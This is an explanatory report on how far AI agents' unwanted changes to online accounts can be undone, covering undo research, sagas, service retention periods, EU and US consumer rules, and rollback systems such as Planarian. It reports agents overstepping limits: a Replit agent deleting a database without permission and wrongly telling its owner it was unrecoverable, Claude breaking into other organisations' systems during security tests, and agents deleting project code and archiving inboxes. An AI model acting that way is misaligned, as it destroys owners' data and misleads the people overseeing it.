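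Agents can also be wrong about whether a change is reversible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database without the permission of its owner, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for entrepreneurs. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Replit used checkpoints to reverse the deletion, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). A Replit spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated the answer, and the company changed it to search Replit's documentation before advising users.

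Asking an agent to clean up is also risky. One user in the file study told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Another switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. To clean up safely, an agent needs a reliable record of which items it made. Otherwise it has to guess from names and dates, and a duplicate customer record can look exactly like the original.

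Companies that keep full records can search them, but this too can be slow and incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and the company later found a fourth break-in in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

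Anthropic reported on September 9 that the wider search had found no further cases of similar or greater severity. According to the White House statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic discovered the incidents involving government systems only late that month. A search for break-ins may well miss a form that any visitor could have submitted. It is similarly hard to find what an agent left in an account, because a stray draft or a changed preference involves no forbidden action for a scan to detect.

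Questionable records are easier to catch before they enter the main data. IT Brew describes a cleaning-service company where employees upload job-completion forms and an agent decides whether each one updates an existing record or becomes a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid. CJ Combs, a consultant, added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary holding area, where an employee can undo a mistake if the agent detects duplicates or overwriting. This suits a business where one process creates all the records, but it would not catch a notification setting that an agent changed on another page.

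### What incident reports leave out

None of these sources shows how often agents cause harm. The 207 incidents and exploits come from products with millions of users, and nobody knows how many sessions those users ran without harm. The 39% figure for deletion is a share of the reports, not of all sessions or even of the sessions that go wrong.

Reporting also distorts the mix. Suppose that leftovers of type i occur nᵢ times and that each has a probability rᵢ of producing a public report. The expected share of type i among all reports is then roughly

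nᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼrⱼ.

Suppose agents leave 100,000 stray drafts and wipe ten databases (these numbers are invented). If one in 100,000 drafts and half the wiped databases are reported, the public record will contain about one draft and five databases. Wiped databases would then appear five times as common as stray drafts, although they are actually 10,000 times rarer.

How likely an incident is to be reported depends on who is affected as well as how bad the damage is. Developers have public bug trackers and know how to use them. A repair shop owner who finds two unexpected products in a cart removes them, and may assume that a colleague added them. The Philadelphia tip became news because a company searched its records and told the police, and because the tip concerned a murder. A similar message sent through a furniture shop's contact form would probably have gone into a spam folder unnoticed.

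None of the cases above involves an unwanted purchase, booking or subscription in a customer's own account. That does not show that agents rarely make them, because a customer who spots one can often cancel it or ask for a refund, and neither step produces a public report. The same applies to personal agents, which work in the accounts where people are least likely to notice an unexplained draft or a lapsed notification.

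Exploration is just as hard to find in the record. Zhong and colleagues sort the model's mistakes into wrong goals, wrong scope, incorrect tool use, failure to follow instructions, and following an attacker's instructions. Pressing a button to learn what it does could fall under several of these categories, and a user who sees only the result cannot tell whether the agent was experimenting or made an error.

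## What theory says can be undone

Since the 1970s, researchers working on editors, databases and operating systems have studied the conditions under which software can undo a change. Most of this work predates AI agents, but the obstacles to undoing a change are the same whether a person or an agent made it.

### Identical, equivalent or acceptable

Restoring the whole account to its state before the session would erase later work. A better target is the state the account would be in now if the agent had done only what the user asked (A*). There are three standards for comparing A* with the account's state after a clean-up (A′).

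- **Identical:** A′ = A* in every stored field, including logs and internal numbers.
- **Equivalent:** f(A′) = f(A*), where f discards details that do not affect how the account works, such as timestamps.
- **Acceptable:** A′ differs from A* in ways that matter, but the owner is willing to carry on from there.

Compensating actions rarely meet the first standard. They correct an error but leave evidence that it happened. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a reversed bank transfer, which leaves two transfers on the statement where there should be none. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, by Colombo and Pace, reserves the term "rollback" for a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the action or of its removal.

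The duplicate customer in the repair shop's database is a typical case. Deleting it brings the count back to 212, but many databases never reuse a record number, so the next real customer gets a higher number than if the duplicate had never existed. The activity log now shows a creation and a deletion, and any colleague who is notified of new customers still has the message. For most purposes the result is equivalent to A*. The log entries are useful, since they may be the owner's only evidence of what the agent did.

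### Undo in editors

Restoring an exact earlier state is difficult even when one person is editing a document on one computer. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, examines the rule that any command followed by undo should leave the system exactly as if neither had happened. No realistic program can obey this rule if it also applies to undo itself, so that a second undo cancels the first.

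The proof starts in a state s₀. Command a leads to state s_a, and undo leads back to s₀. Similarly, command b leads from s₀ to s_b, and undo leads back to s₀. A second undo must reverse the first, so it must restore s_a in the first case and s_b in the second. But the system is in s₀ both times, and the same command in the same state has the same result, so s_a = s_b. Since a and b can be any commands, all commands do the same thing, and the system has at most two states.

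Real programs avoid this by storing a history as well as the document. The history differs between the two cases even though the document is the same. An undo that can itself be undone must therefore keep a record of what it reversed. Mancini and colleagues describe the resulting state as equivalent but not identical to the earlier one.

The undo history is usually a list of operations, and the program needs an inverse for each. Prakash and Knister point out in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* that the inverse may depend on data that the operation destroyed. For example, a program cannot reverse "delete the character at position 10" unless it stored the deleted character.

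Linear undo reverses the operations in a list one at a time, starting with the most recent. If the list is A B C D E, a user must reverse E, D and C before reversing B. If B is an agent's change and C, D and E are the owner's work from the same morning, undoing B this way does more damage than it repairs. One variant reverses E, D, C and B, then redoes C, D and E. Other people may briefly see their work disappear, and the redone operations may give wrong results because B is missing.

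Selective undo reverses a single operation and leaves later ones in place. Prakash and Knister developed it for text editors that several people use at once, where each person expects undo to reverse their own last change and not a colleague's. The program finds the operation by a tag, such as the user's name or the time, and adjusts its inverse to fit the current document. Suppose one user inserts x at position 4 of "abcd" and another then inserts y at position 1, giving "yabcxd". To undo the first insertion, the program must delete the character at position 5, because position 4 now holds the c. If a later operation depends on the one to be reversed, the program refuses until someone has undone the later one.

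Their example of such a dependency starts with a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. Undoing the first operation halves the radius, and undoing the second restores it to 12. A user who undoes only the doubling gets a circle of radius 2, a size it never had. If the user then undoes the second operation too, the radius becomes 12. Undoing the second operation first and then the doubling returns the circle to its original radius of 6.

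Researchers disagreed about how strict the check should be. Berlage argues in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that users find it more natural if the program considers only the old command and the current state, not what happened in between. That may suit someone editing a drawing, who can see an odd result. An owner often cannot see what depends on a record, so the stricter check is safer for accounts. Selecting changes by user would not work if the agent used the owner's login, because the service would put the same name on the agent's changes and the owner's. The time of each change may still distinguish them if the owner was not working during the agent's session.

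### Sagas

Databases normally protect data by grouping operations into a transaction. Other users see none of the transaction's changes until it commits, which makes them permanent. If something fails before then, the database discards them all. This suits operations that take milliseconds, but a transaction that stayed open for an hour while an agent explored could lock colleagues out of the records it had touched.

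Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which other users' transactions can run between. The designer supplies compensating transactions C₁, C₂ and so on for the steps. The database then guarantees either the complete sequence

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the step after Tⱼ fails, a partial sequence followed by its compensations in reverse order,

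T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Compensations run in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one. Colombo and Pace illustrate this with an online bookshop that takes a book out of stock, packs it and charges the customer, and then arranges a courier. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the book, then adds it back to the stock. The compensation for the stock change also emails the customer to say that the order failed, so it does more than reverse the original step. If a compensation fails, a person has to take over.

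Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends making each compensation idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. If an agent has switched off overdue-invoice alerts, setting them to "on" is idempotent, but clicking the switch again is not, because the click will turn the alerts off if the owner has already restored them.

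Sagas protect against less than an account owner might hope. Other people can see each step as soon as it finishes, so a colleague can log a complaint under the duplicate customer before anyone deletes it. Compensating in reverse order undoes the agent's own later steps first, but it doesn't undo the colleague's. The guarantee also covers only runs that fail partway. In the basic procedure that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensation after each successful step and discards them all when the whole run succeeds. Most exploratory sessions would end without an error, so the system would discard the clean-up instructions before anyone had looked for leftovers. Some designs keep compensations after completion, and an agent that explores accounts would need one of those.

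### Replaying what users did

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo function for the people who run a mail service. One of their examples is an administrator who sets up a spam filter incorrectly, so that users lose mail until someone finds the fault. Recovery has three stages:

1. Rewind returns the entire system, including the operating system, to a stored copy from before the mistake.
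2. Repair is whatever the administrator then changes, such as the filter's configuration.
3. Replay runs the users' later requests again on the repaired system, so that they keep the mail that arrived in the meantime.

Replay depends on recording users' requests rather than the changes the faulty system made to the data. The log has to identify messages and folders in a way that still works after the rewind. Mail software often refers to a message by its position in a folder, so replaying "delete message 12" after a repair could remove the wrong one. Brown and Patterson therefore gave every message a permanent identifier. Thirteen types of request were enough to cover the mail store's most common functions.

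Things that people have already seen are harder to handle. If a message that a user has read is missing or different after replay, the system puts a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain. If the user deleted a message after reading it and its content has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion, because the user's reason for it may no longer hold. The system also does not retry a request that visibly failed the first time, because the user has probably worked around the failure already, for example by making a folder with a different name. Software can repeat a user's requests exactly, but the user chose them in response to what was on the screen, so the result can only be acceptable to the user.

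The administrator can also remove requests from the log before replay. This is close to what the repair shop's owner needs, which is to rewind to before the session, remove the agent's unwanted requests and replay everyone else's. However, only the company that runs the platform could do this, and the prototype rewinds the whole service at once, for all its users.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) reduces how much has to run again. Its system, Retro, repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. The stated goal is the state A* described above, with the attacker's actions gone and all legitimate ones intact. During normal use, Retro saves periodic checkpoints of the files and records which programs read and wrote which data. Once the administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the files it changed, leaves the action out,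 and reruns later actions that used those files, skipping any whose relevant input is unchanged. For example, if the attacker changed one line of the password file, a login that depended only on another user's line does not need to run again.

Retro repaired the computer without help in six of ten test scenarios. In two others, the user had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, the user had to redo some operations by hand. If a repair changes text that a user has already seen in a terminal window, Retro sends that user the differences. If the attacker's program had connected to another computer, Retro stops until the administrator decides what to do.

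Retro's record-keeping slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and produced between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload. Retro deletes the oldest logs when it runs out of space, and it cannot recover from a break-in whose logs are gone. Kim and colleagues estimate that a 2 TB disk would hold about a year of history for a conference website. These results come from a single computer whose operating system can monitor every program. An account owner cannot monitor an online service in this way, and one click may affect mail, billing and a shop that run on separate systems.

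### How an old copy erases new work

Without such records, the usual remedy is to restore an earlier copy. Suppose the repair shop's platform stores all notification settings as one record. On Monday the agent turns off the overdue-invoice alerts. On Wednesday the owner changes the address that alerts go to, on the same page, without noticing that the overdue-invoice alerts are off. On Friday the owner notices and restores the copy from before Monday's session.

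| Time | Alerts | Address for alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the session | On | Old |
| Monday, after the session | Off | Old |
| Wednesday, after the owner's edit | Off | New |
| Friday, after restoring the saved copy | On | Old |
| What the owner wanted | On | New |

The restored page looks right because the switch is on again. But the alerts now go to an address nobody reads, so the owner still does not hear about overdue invoices. No other saved copy would have helped, because the combination in the last row had never existed.

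Reversing only the agent's change avoids this. For each field that the agent changed, let v₀ be the value before the session, v₁ the value that the agent left and v₂ the value now. If v₂ = v₁, the undo restores v₀. Otherwise, someone has changed the field since the session, and the owner should decide which value to keep. The agent never touched the address, so it stays as it is. This rule can still overturn a deliberate choice. If the owner had seen on Wednesday that the alerts were off and decided to leave them off, v₂ would equal v₁ and the undo would turn them back on.

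### Conditions for recovery

Putting this research together gives five conditions for returning to an equivalent state.

1. The system recorded the action, so someone can find out what changed.
2. The old value still exists, or there was nothing there before.
3. An inverse action exists, and whoever is cleaning up has permission to use it.
4. Nobody else has changed the same data since or added work that depends on it.
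5. No outside party has acted on the change.

The record has to describe what happened, not what the agent thought had happened. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder and did not notice that the command failed. It then moved a user's files into the folder one at a time, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent looked for the files in a place that had never existed.

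Most of the conditions become harder to meet over time, as services delete old copies to save space, colleagues edit records, and recipients read their mail. If the fourth condition fails, someone usually has to merge two sets of changes by hand. Once an outside party has acted, the best possible result is an acceptable state. For example, a company cannot take back a posted letter, but it can phone the customer and ask them to ignore it.

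The table applies these conditions to the six leftovers from the repair shop's session. It assumes that the owner knows about all of them.

| Leftover | Record and old value | Inverse action | What others may have done | Best likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | The draft is visible, and nothing preceded it | Delete it | Nothing, unless the mailbox is shared | Equivalent |
| Duplicate customer | The record is visible, but may look like the original | Delete it, if the login has permission | Logged work under it, which someone must move first | Equivalent if unused, otherwise acceptable |
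| Alerts turned off | The page shows only "off", but the old value can only be "on" | Set them to on | Let invoices go unpaid while the alerts were off | Equivalent if no alert was due, otherwise acceptable |
| Reports trial | The billing page or a confirmation email shows it | Cancel before it renews | The provider has opened it and may allow only one per customer | Acceptable |
| Two products in the cart | Both are visible in a cart that was empty | Remove them | Paid for them without checking | Equivalent if unpaid, otherwise acceptable |
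| Forty product views | The list may show each view and its time | Delete the entries, if the shop allows it | The shop's software may have used them already | Equivalent for the list, unknown for anything inferred from it |

None of the six changes is likely to be undone to the identical standard. Several take only a click or two to reverse, though, and the owner's main difficulty is learning that they need reversing. The changes don't depend on one another, so the owner doesn't have to undo them in reverse order and can start with the trial, which will cost money if nobody cancels it in time.

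### Rollback in research on agents

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any form of rollback. The survey covers selected research rather than the whole field, and it does not measure what commercial products can do.

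Ding and colleagues divide rollback into three kinds. Internal-state rollback reverts something in the agent's memory, such as a stored fact. Workflow rollback compensates for a partly completed multi-step task, much as a saga does. External-effect rollback undoes a side effect, such as a payment or a deletion. They judge this last kind to be the rarest but don't count it separately. The total of 27 covers all three kinds, so it is weak evidence of how many systems could help an account owner.

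Their definition treats any effect outside the agent as external, so deleting a record from the user's own database counts, even if the user can restore it from the trash in a few seconds. For an account owner, it is more useful to count only effects outside the account as external, because a change becomes much harder to reverse once it has reached a supplier, a customer or a bank. All six of the repair shop's leftovers are external under the first definition, but only the trial clearly is under the second, though the duplicate record or the cart could become external later.

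Ding and colleagues also propose that an agent attach to each action a reference to the stored information that led to it. Suppose an agent has wrongly noted that clicking a label on a settings page only opens a submenu. Once someone discovers the error, these references would point to every click the agent made because of that note, possibly over many sessions. Without them, correcting the note would prevent further mistakes, but the owner would still have to search for the switches those clicks had changed.

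## What the undo, trash and version history of common services restore

Most recovery tools in online services protect against deletion. A trash folder, for example, holds deleted items for a few weeks. But an exploring agent mostly adds or changes things, and a trash folder does not list new drafts or records. It still helps during clean-up, because an owner who deletes the wrong customer record can restore it. Each retention period below is listed with the month in which it was current, since providers change them.

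### Documents

In September 2026, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, anyone with permission to edit a Google Docs document could open its version history, see who had changed it and when, and restore an earlier version. Restoring replaces the whole text, including any later work by the owner and colleagues. To keep that work, a user can copy the earlier version and use it to replace only the damaged passages in the current document. This takes longer, and the user has to find those passages first.

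On some paid plans, a user can select a passage and see who edited it. Google Sheets has an edit history for each cell, but it may omit added or deleted rows and columns, formatting, and changes made by formulas. If an agent deletes a row to see what a menu item does, the user may have to compare whole versions of the spreadsheet to find the deletion.

Google does not say how long it keeps versions, and it sometimes merges them. If it merges the owner's last edits before a session with the agent's first ones, no stored version shows the file as it was before the session. Google does not merge versions that a user has named, and it allows up to 40 named versions per document and 15 per spreadsheet. An owner can therefore create a checkpoint by naming the latest version before letting an agent in.

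These instructions cover a file's content but not its sharing permissions. If an agent opened a document to anyone with the link, restoring last week's text will probably leave it open, so the owner should check the sharing menu separately.

Services that keep old versions and deleted items may also let users erase them. A file's owner can permanently erase its unnamed versions by choosing "Delete history" and then "Delete forever", and Gmail has an "Empty Trash now" link. An exploring agent like the one Liu and colleagues built could reach either control if it used the owner's login. Anyone who sets up such an agent should block these controls first.

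### Mail and calendars

How long deleted mail stays recoverable depends on the provider and on who runs the account. In May 2026, Gmail users could move messages out of the trash for 30 days, after which Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* describes them as unrecoverable. Administrators of company accounts had 25 more days to recover them in May 2024, according to Google's guidance for administrators. In August 2026, Microsoft kept messages in Outlook.com's Deleted Items folder for 30 days and let users recover them for another 30. At the University of Texas, which uses Microsoft 365, the second period was 14 days in June 2026.

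All of these tools restore individual messages. According to University of Texas' *Recover Deleted Email*, Microsoft 365 mailboxes have no user-specific backups, restore points or saved states, so a user cannot restore a whole mailbox to how it was before a session. Archived messages don't go to the trash folder, so it also can't be used to undo an agent's archiving, as when Gemini 3 Pro archived the entire inbox in the AI Village.

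Drafts have less protection than sent or received mail. As of April 2026, Google's *Gmail messages are missing* says that users cannot recover a discarded draft. The repair shop's owner can easily delete the agent's two-word draft, but an owner who clears the whole drafts folder, or asks an agent to do it, may permanently lose a half-written email.

Google Calendar has a separate trash for each calendar and keeps deleted events there for 30 days. GRCC's *Restoring a Deleted Event*, a college help page, still gave this period in June 2026. Anyone with permission to edit the calendar can restore an event or delete it forever. Restoring an event does not fully restore its arrangements with other people. Deleting it also removes it from guests' calendars, and they have to reply again once its creator restores it, according to Google's Calendar instructions of May 2024. If the meeting room is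 no longer available, Calendar crosses it out on the restored event. When a user removes an event that somebody else organised, Calendar notifies the organiser that the user has declined, which is an external effect.

### Customer records

Salesforce, a widely used customer database, keeps deleted records for 15 days as of July 2026, according to Salesforce's *Restoring Deleted Records*. Zoho CRM, a competitor, kept them for 60 days as of June 2026, according to Zoho's *Recycle Bin*. Both periods start when somebody deletes the record. An owner can therefore delete a duplicate that an agent created a year ago and still have the full period to restore it. If the agent deletes a real customer's record, however, a Salesforce user has only 15 days from that deletion to notice and restore it.

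Merging two records is riskier than deleting one. A merge deletes one record and attaches its linked records, such as complaints, to the other. Salesforce can restore the deleted record, but it cannot move the linked records back. If the repair shop has two real customers named Maria Costa and the owner merges them, mistaking one for the agent's duplicate, restoring the second customer would leave all the complaints under the first. Someone would then have to read each complaint to work out which customer had made it. The owner can avoid this by checking whether the suspected duplicate has any linked records and, if it has none, deleting it instead of merging.

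A recycle bin cannot undo an agent's edits to a record. Customer databases such as Salesforce can keep a field history, which lists old and new values with the time and the login, but usually only for fields that an administrator has chosen in advance. The owner can see that someone changed a phone number and what it was before, but has to re-enter the old number by hand. The history also cannot show a value from before the administrator switched it on.

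### Settings and carts

Settings often have no history. Google advises Gmail users with missing mail to look for filters marked "Delete it" or "Skip Inbox", then check their forwarding settings. Users must correct each setting by hand and remember what it was before, because Google's instructions offer no list of earlier settings and no way to restore them as a group.

A changed setting can also cause other data to pass its recovery period before the owner notices. Suppose an agent exploring Gmail's filter menu leaves a filter that sends a supplier's messages to the trash, and the owner finds it 70 days later. The owner can remove the filter to protect future mail and can recover the messages from the last 30 days, but Gmail has permanently deleted those from the first 40.

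An owner may also mistake an agent's change for an intruder's. Google warns users who find their mail going to an unfamiliar address that someone may have unauthorised access. That advice is sound, but an owner whose agent set up the forwarding address could waste time changing passwords and looking for an intruder.

A shopping cart usually has a button to remove each product but no record of earlier contents. The repair shop's owner can easily restore the cart because it was empty before the session. If it had held twelve replacement screens and the agent had changed the quantity to one to compare delivery prices, the cart would not show the original number. Once the owner pays for unwanted products, getting the money back depends on the seller's return policy or consumer law.

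### Subscriptions and free trials

Cancelling a subscription normally stops future charges, but it may not bring back money already paid. In the European Union, a consumer who buys online can withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't need to show that an agent placed the order. According to the European Union's *Returns*, which the EU last checked in April 2026, the period runs from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services. The buyer generally pays to send goods back. The right does not cover hotel bookings, car rentals or concert tickets for particular dates, which an agent could buy by pressing "Reserve" to see the next page. It also does not protect the repair shop's owner, who is buying for a business and has to rely on the platform's terms.

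ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) explains that since June 19, 2026, businesses that sell to EU consumers through a website or app have had to let them withdraw from the contract there too, even if the business is outside the EU. The directive (Council of the EU, 2023) requires a prominent button labeled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The consumer gives or confirms a name, the contract and an address for the confirmation, then presses a second button to submit the withdrawal. The seller must acknowledge it with the date and time. An exploring agent might press the first button too, but the form and the second button make it less likely to cancel something the user wanted.

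Free trials weaken this protection. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-565/22* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) concerned Sofatutor, a learning platform whose subscriptions were free for 30 days and paid after that. The court decided that the consumer has only one right of withdrawal, unless the seller failed to make the total price clear enough. The 14-day withdrawal period starts with the contract, so it ends while the trial is still free. A user who discovers the subscription from its first charge is normally too late to withdraw, although cancelling may still prevent the next charge.

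Withdrawing in time does not guarantee a full refund either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-234/25* (2026) concerned Sky Österreich, an Austrian broadcaster whose terms made streaming customers give up the right of withdrawal. The court held that a provider cannot exclude this right if the service is designed to adapt to the user's behaviour, for example by recommending programmes. But customers who asked for the service to start immediately must pay for the period in which they used it or, in some cases, for the value of what they watched. An agent that opened many films to learn the menus could in principle increase the amount the customer owes.

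US federal rules focus on stopping further charges. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required sellers to make ending a subscription at least as easy as starting one. An appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis, and it was not in effect as of May 2026, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) asked for comments on a possible replacement until April 13, 2026. The older rule still in force covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, and FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers.

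The main federal law on online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the consumer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC still enforces it through lawsuits. According to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026), the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer on October 2, partly over how the retailer disclosed the way to cancel automatic refills. Some states and cities have their own rules. Since October 1, 2026, New York City has required cancelling to be as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

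Both legal systems rely on the customer having seen the terms. If an agent clicks "Try it free" in an account with a payment card on file, only the agent may have seen the price. It is then harder to determine whether the seller informed the customer or obtained their consent than whether the page displayed the price clearly.

The table compares the main recovery options. "Not documented" means that the provider's instructions do not cover the point.

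| Service and date | Time limit | What the user can restore | Effect on later edits | Can the user tell the agent's actions apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs text, September 2026 | Not documented | A whole version, or a copy of it | Restoring replaces them, copying keeps them | Only if the agent has its own login |
| Gmail messages, May 2026 | 30 days | Selected messages | None | Not documented |
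| Gmail drafts, April 2026 | No recovery after discarding | Nothing | None | Not documented |
| Outlook.com messages, August 2026 | 30 days, then 30 more | Selected messages | None | Not documented |
| Google Calendar events, June 2026 | 30 days | Selected events, but guests must reply again | None | Not documented |
| Salesforce deleted records, July 2026 | 15 days | Selected records | Linked records that a merge moved stay where they are | Not documented |
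| Gmail filters and forwarding, April 2026 | No history documented | Each setting, by hand | Only the setting that the user changes | Not documented |
| Typical shopping cart | Usually no history | Each item, by hand | Only the item that the user changes | Usually not |
| EU consumer subscription, 2026 | 14 days from the contract | The payment, minus a charge for use | Not applicable | The seller's acknowledgement covers only the withdrawal |

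If the agent had its own login for shared documents and customer databases, a history that records names could separate its changes from the owner's, and an administrator could limit what it can delete. This is less practical for a personal mailbox or shop account, which usually has one login, so the owner should at least write down when each agent session starts and ends.

### When undo itself fails

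Undo can cause new damage. In *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reported that undoing the agent's changes deleted the whole file, even though it had existed before the agent edited it. This happened both times the user tried it that day, in a version of the editor built on February 15, 2026. A reply on the company's forum called it a known issue that several users had reported.

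The report does not establish the cause. The editor may have wrongly recorded the agent's edit as the creation of a new file, since undoing a file's creation deletes it. The reply suggested three other ways to get the file back: an earlier checkpoint in the chat, Git, or the editor's own file timeline. It also advised saving a version in Git before accepting or reversing an agent's changes. Mailboxes and shopping carts have no such fallbacks, but their owners can export or take screenshots of what matters before pressing undo.

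Users can also misjudge an undo function that works correctly. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a guide for designers of AI products, lists several common problems: users may not realise that they can reverse an automated action, may not know how, or may not know which actions the undo covers. The last problem is especially serious after an exploratory session, which can leave changes on many pages. If a button is labelled only "Undo", the owner cannot tell whether it will reverse the last click or an hour of work.

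Help pages describe how a provider intends its tools to work, so they would not reveal a fault like Cursor's. A simple test would involve having an agent make known changes in a test account, having a person make later edits, and then following the provider's recovery instructions. Comparing the result with the intended state would show whether the agent's changes were gone and the person's edits had survived. Repeating the test a day before and a day after each deadline would also check the published retention periods.

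## Experiments with automatic rollback for agents

With trash folders and version histories, a person has to find and reverse each change. Researchers have built systems that automatically return an agent to an earlier state, so that it can abandon a mistake and try another route. Most restore only what is on the computer where the agent runs, but an account's drafts, records and settings are on the provider's servers. Planarian, from September 2026, can also reverse changes on a server, though so far only in a database.

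### How Planarian goes back

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a "statepoint" as a restorable version of everything an agent can change. The local part covers the files and running programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. The remote part covers data the agent has changed on an outside service. Restoring only one part could leave the two inconsistent. For example, if an agent corrected records in a remote database and wrote a local report of its corrections, restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place.

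For the local part, Planarian saves the sandbox's files and the memory of its running programs, storing only what has changed since the last statepoint. The outside service may have no way to save a copy of its data, so Planarian places a proxy between the agent and the service. The agent sends its requests through this proxy using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. The proxy saves the old data before each change and records a compensating action. If it has no compensating action for a request, it blocks the request from reaching the service.

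The local and remote parts must describe the same moment. Planarian therefore waits for running commands to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox while it saves the files and programs. It also records how many requests the agent has sent. To return to a statepoint taken after request 14, Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions for all later requests in reverse order, as a saga does. It then restores the files and programs. The agent keeps its record of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state.

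### One database update and its reversal

Planarian's prototype proxy handles SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases. Suppose the repair shop's agent reached the customer database through such a proxy and ran an update giving all business customers 30 days to pay. The database has only two business customers. Customer 41 previously had 14 days, and customer 58 had 7.

The proxy expands the agent's single statement into three:

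1. The before-image copies the rows that are about to change, with their old values of 14 and 7 days.
2. The agent's own statement sets both values to 30.
3. The after-image records the keys of the changed rows, 41 and 58.

The database runs all three as one transaction, so it can never make the change without also saving the data needed to reverse it. The proxy undoes the update by writing 14 and 7 back. These values can't be derived from the agent's statement, which contains only the number 30. If the agent deletes rows, the proxy can restore them from the before-image. If the agent adds rows, there are no old values to save, and the proxy undoes the change by deleting the rows whose keys are in the after-image.

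This works only if nobody else changes the same data. Suppose that after the agent's update, a colleague gives customer 58 a special term of 60 days. A rollback would replace the colleague's 60 with 7. The after-image, as Guo and colleagues describe it, contains the keys of the changed rows but not the values the agent left in them, so the proxy cannot detect that someone has edited the row since. The researchers guarantee consistency only for data that no other party affects. A customer database that several people use throughout the day does not meet this condition during those hours, but it might at night.

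A correct rollback can also come too late. If the colleague had written to customer 41 about the new 30-day term, restoring the 14 days would not withdraw the letter. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where a system cancels an effect but an outside consequence of it survives. The proxy cannot compensate for the letter because the letter does not pass through it.

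### What the Planarian tests measured

Guo and colleagues tested the remote part on 50 tasks in which an agent changes a PostgreSQL database. They had a language model generate the requests, then replayed them with and without Planarian so that differences in the model's choices could not affect the comparison. Planarian took a statepoint after every request, and the test included rolling back both the sandbox and the database.

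The tasks took 3% longer with Planarian. The extra SQL statements made each exchange with the database take 1.3 times as long, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time because the exchanges are very short compared with the model's response time. For purely local work, Planarian added 1% on nine system-administration tasks and under 3% on 16 software-configuration tasks. Making a full copy at every step added 20% and 59%, respectively.

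Statepoints are therefore fast enough to take after every action. However, the 3% measures only time, and an account owner would also need to know how often the restored database differed from the original, and how.

The paper also reports that Planarian improved task quality by up to 15 times. That figure comes from the video game Mario, in which the agent could return to an earlier point after dying instead of starting again. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, the score rose by a factor of 1.4. Some of the improvement may come from saving statepoints rather than returning to them, because saving can affect the game's timing. An agent that saved statepoints but could not return to them also scored higher than one without Planarian. The games also didn't involve other people, such as colleagues or customers, who might act on a change before the agent undid it.

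Applying the method to the repair shop's account would take much more work, because the agent there clicks through web pages and each click sends a request in the platform's own format. Someone would have to write rules for rewriting and compensating each kind of request, as the researchers did for SQL. If the agent used a browser inside the sandbox with ordinary internet access, its clicks would bypass the proxy. Rolling back the sandbox would then restore the browser to an earlier page, but the products would still be in the shop's cart.

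The proxy's refusals prevent changes that nobody could reverse, but they also limit what an agent can learn by exploring. If the proxy refuses an unfamiliar operation, the agent can't find out what it does by trying it.

### Restoring files and the agent's context

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore an agent's working folder together with its context, the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each decision. At every decision t, the system saves a checkpoint

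dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ),

where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the state of the folder. An agent that can make no further progress chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the folder and the context from that checkpoint, then adds the note to the context.

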